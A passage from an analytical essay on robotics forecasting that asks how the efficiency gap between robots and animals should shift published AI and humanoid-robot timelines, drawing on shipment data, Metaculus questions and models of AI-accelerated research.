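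The gap also doesn't close smoothly. Bee-Nav cut the memory needed for one homing task by a factor of several hundred in a single step. A year earlier, a forecaster assuming a two-year halving time would have expected that reduction to take about 17 years. Such steps are hard to predict, so a T that assumes smooth progress is at best an average over many tasks.

A robot can also have several gaps at once. Suppose it has to wait six years for better chips, four for cheaper training and ten for better batteries. If engineers work on all three in parallel, the total delay is ten years, the longest of the three, rather than their sum of twenty. The forecast therefore depends on the slowest component, which in a small flying robot is likely to be the battery or the actuators rather than the brain.

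Finally, the formula leaves out the time it takes to build factories, persuade customers and satisfy regulators, which can delay an efficient robot as much as an inefficient one.

### Counting the gap twice

Whether to add the delay to a forecast depends on the forecasting method. Suppose Anna and Ben are both predicting when a robot will do most housework. Anna expects AI to do all office work by 2028 and assumes that housework will follow in the same year. Ben plots how well robots have done household chores each year and extends the line to 2033.

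Anna has left out whatever makes physical work harder than office work, so she may need to add years. Ben's trend line already includes the effect of his robots' weak batteries, lack of practice and clumsy hands, because it rose only as fast as engineers overcame those problems. If he adds six years for the efficiency gap, moving his forecast from 2033 to 2039, he counts the gap twice.

Ben's forecast could also be wrong because extending the line assumes that engineers will keep closing the gap at the old pace. He should move the date earlier if AI speeds up their research, and later if the early gains came from easy chores and harder ones remain, such as handling wet glasses and tangled cables. Neither correction is a reason to add the whole gap again.

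### What the published forecasts date

The shortest forecasts are about software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

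Neither milestone requires a robot. The evidence for both comes from AI research, including an estimate that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anyone who reads 2027 as a date for dangerous physical machines is making Anna's mistake. (The date could still matter for physical harm that needs no new robots.)

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). "Full automation" presumably includes plumbing and surgery, which Erdil expects to come late because of his argument from evolution, so the date probably already includes a delay for physical work. He still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Figure's robot needed over a minute per towel in 2026, so this prediction will be easy to check.

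Some of the boldest dates come from people who sell robots or the chips inside them. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, lists several. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability within the year. If completing 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes is a fair guide, they haven't done so yet. Elon Musk expects Tesla's humanoid to be on public sale by the end of 2027, at a price that could fall as low as $20,000, but a sale date doesn't establish how much the robot will be able to do.

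The sceptics mostly don't give dates. Yann LeCun said in January that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics called the idea that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. His view carries some weight because his company sells humanoids. Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap isn't a forecast either, because it assumes a fixed rate of data collection. If Brooks is right that robots can't learn dexterity from video, delicate work will probably come late, but how late depends on when somebody collects enough data on touch.

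In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. A robot could meet these conditions and still drop one glass in ten, so the question is more about price than reliability.

The next table sets these dates beside others from earlier sections. The last column is a judgement about how each forecaster reasoned.

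| Forecaster | What the date is for | Date | Already includes the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Metaculus forecasters | A robot under $20,000 that learns from video | 74% before 2030 | Largely |
| Sergey Levine | Robots that run a household alone | Median 2030 | Largely |
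| Ajeya Cotra | AI that can sustain itself without people | More likely than not by 2036 | Partly |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Probably |
| Timothy B. Lee | AI that can sustain itself without people | Median about 2076 | Largely |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events, listed in the second column. Someone could consistently expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, robots that run a household in 2030 and full automation in 2040. But Cotra and Lee disagree about the same event, which Lee thinks might never happen.

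Work on an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots at an accelerating rate, measures time from an event instead of a calendar year. In *The industrial explosion*, the research group Forethought expects it to begin after AI has rapidly improved itself, and to go more slowly than that self-improvement. While AI was still directing human workers, the workers might become twice as productive, their organizations might be run three times as well, and their number might double, for a total gain of about tenfold. Once robots took over the physical work, their initial doubling time of about a year might eventually shrink to days or weeks.

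Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting rate from data on American industry, which suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. Both rates describe how quickly a robot population could grow after machines can do the work, so a forecaster still has to estimate when that will be.

### How many robots there are now

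Production of humanoids is growing quickly from a very low level. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in all of 2025.

Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half of the year. At that pace, shipments would double roughly every eight months. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 shipments for the full year, which now requires only 12,000 in the last quarter.

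We can learn little about useful physical work from these numbers. In the first half of 2026, 13% of the robots went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 machines combined. Much of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and other public places. A robot that entertains visitors doesn't have to be as efficient or reliable as a worker, so sales of such robots are poor evidence that the gap is closing.

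Market forecasts for 2030 are fairly modest. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects worldwide shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids that year. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 446,000 a year for China, not counting robots that companies build for their own use. If shipments grew at a constant percentage rate from 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's figure in 2030, manufacturers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids over those five years.

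Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) gives a far higher estimate of 3.47 million robots sold for domestic tasks alone before 2031. Only 23 people had contributed to it by October 2025, and current sales make it look too high.

A breakthrough in what robots can do could speed up production by raising demand. Epoch AI finds that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Present output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

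Drones don't face this delay. Manufacturers made about 16 million in 2025, and production in Ukraine grew out of small workshops, without purpose-built factories. A new capability could therefore spread much faster among drones than among humanoids.

### Would AI-run research close the gap sooner?

If AI takes over much of robotics research, T should fall. How far depends on how much of the work involves physical tests that AI can't speed up. Let f be the share of research time that goes on such tests and k the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Then

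new T = old T × (f + (1 − f)/k).

The table applies this to the example with a 700-fold gap and 100-fold slack, which originally gave a delay of 5.6 years. One column uses the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimate for AI progress today, though nobody has measured the speed-up in robotics.

| Share of time spent on physical tests | Delay if the rest is 1.7 times faster | Delay if the rest is 10 times faster |
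|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 90% | 5.4 years | 5.1 years |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated its own research. If that happened, robots might learn a chore from a few demonstrations instead of thousands of hours, and the data shortage would no longer matter much. Patel records that Erdil, in the same discussion, doubts that AI can improve itself that much with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and gives it a 10–20% chance of doing so over the next three years.

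Erdil's doubt seems stronger for robots than for software. Researchers can test a new way to train a chatbot entirely inside a data centre, but they eventually have to test a new gripper on real objects, such as a wet glass. Flying and walking need less physical testing than gripping, because researchers can train control policies for both mostly in simulation.

Durability is slow to test. Testing directly whether a robot hand lasts 10,000 working hours takes almost 14 months of nonstop use. Running a thousand hands for ten hours each would reveal early defects but not slow wear. Engineers can shorten the test by increasing the load or simulating the wear, but then they have to check that the shortcut predicts real failures.

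AI could help with physical tests too, by choosing better experiments and directing many more people to run them. If researchers learned ten times as much from each test, they would need fewer tests, and f would shrink. So physical testing slows AI-run research, but probably not by a fixed amount. Control and learning will most likely improve much faster than batteries, actuators and hands, which would leave the body as the main source of delay.

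### The delay for each kind of machine

The gap should usually add no years to forecasts for single-purpose machines such as weapons and vehicles. They need to run for minutes or hours, which they can already do despite their inefficiency. A forecaster who expects the software for a fully autonomous drone in a particular year has no reason to add time for animal-like efficiency, although testing and military caution could still cause delays.

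For very small machines that must fly continuously and work alone for a long time, a delay of several decades is a reasonable guess. The power use of a one-gram robot would have to fall 20,000-fold for it to hover for 30 days on a small battery. If power use halved every two years, that would take 29 years, and flight hardware may well improve more slowly. A robot that crawled and spent most of its time switched off would need far less improvement.

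A general-purpose robot can plug in, so energy adds no years. Experience probably adds few, because a company can copy the experience it pays for to every robot. Most of the remaining gap is reliability. Figure's robots failed on one toy in 16, and clearing 99% of rooms would require failing on only one in 1,400, so the error rate would have to halve about 6.5 times. If it halved every six to twelve months, which is a guess, this would take about three to seven years.

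Pretraining on human video cut the implied failure rate from about one toy in five to one in 16, so a single improvement can cover a good part of that distance. It therefore seems sensible to add three to seven years to a forecast based only on software, with a wider range for tasks that involve fragile objects or tight fits. A forecast based on robots' own record, such as Levine's, needs no addition. Either way, manufacturers would need some more years to build enough robots for an economy to depend on them.

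A software date needs more years added for a self-sustaining robot population, but energy and computation account for few of them. The robots would need durable hands and the ability to do repairs that nobody has demonstrated, and there would have to be enough of them. If 1.1 million humanoids at the end of 2030 doubled in number every year, they would take almost five years to reach 30 million, and the doubling could start only once robots could build robots. On those assumptions, 2035 is about the earliest plausible date by this route, and it requires solving the hard problems of repair and dexterity by 2030. Adding ten years or more to a 2027 software date is easier to defend. Lee's 50-year median and Levine's date need no addition.
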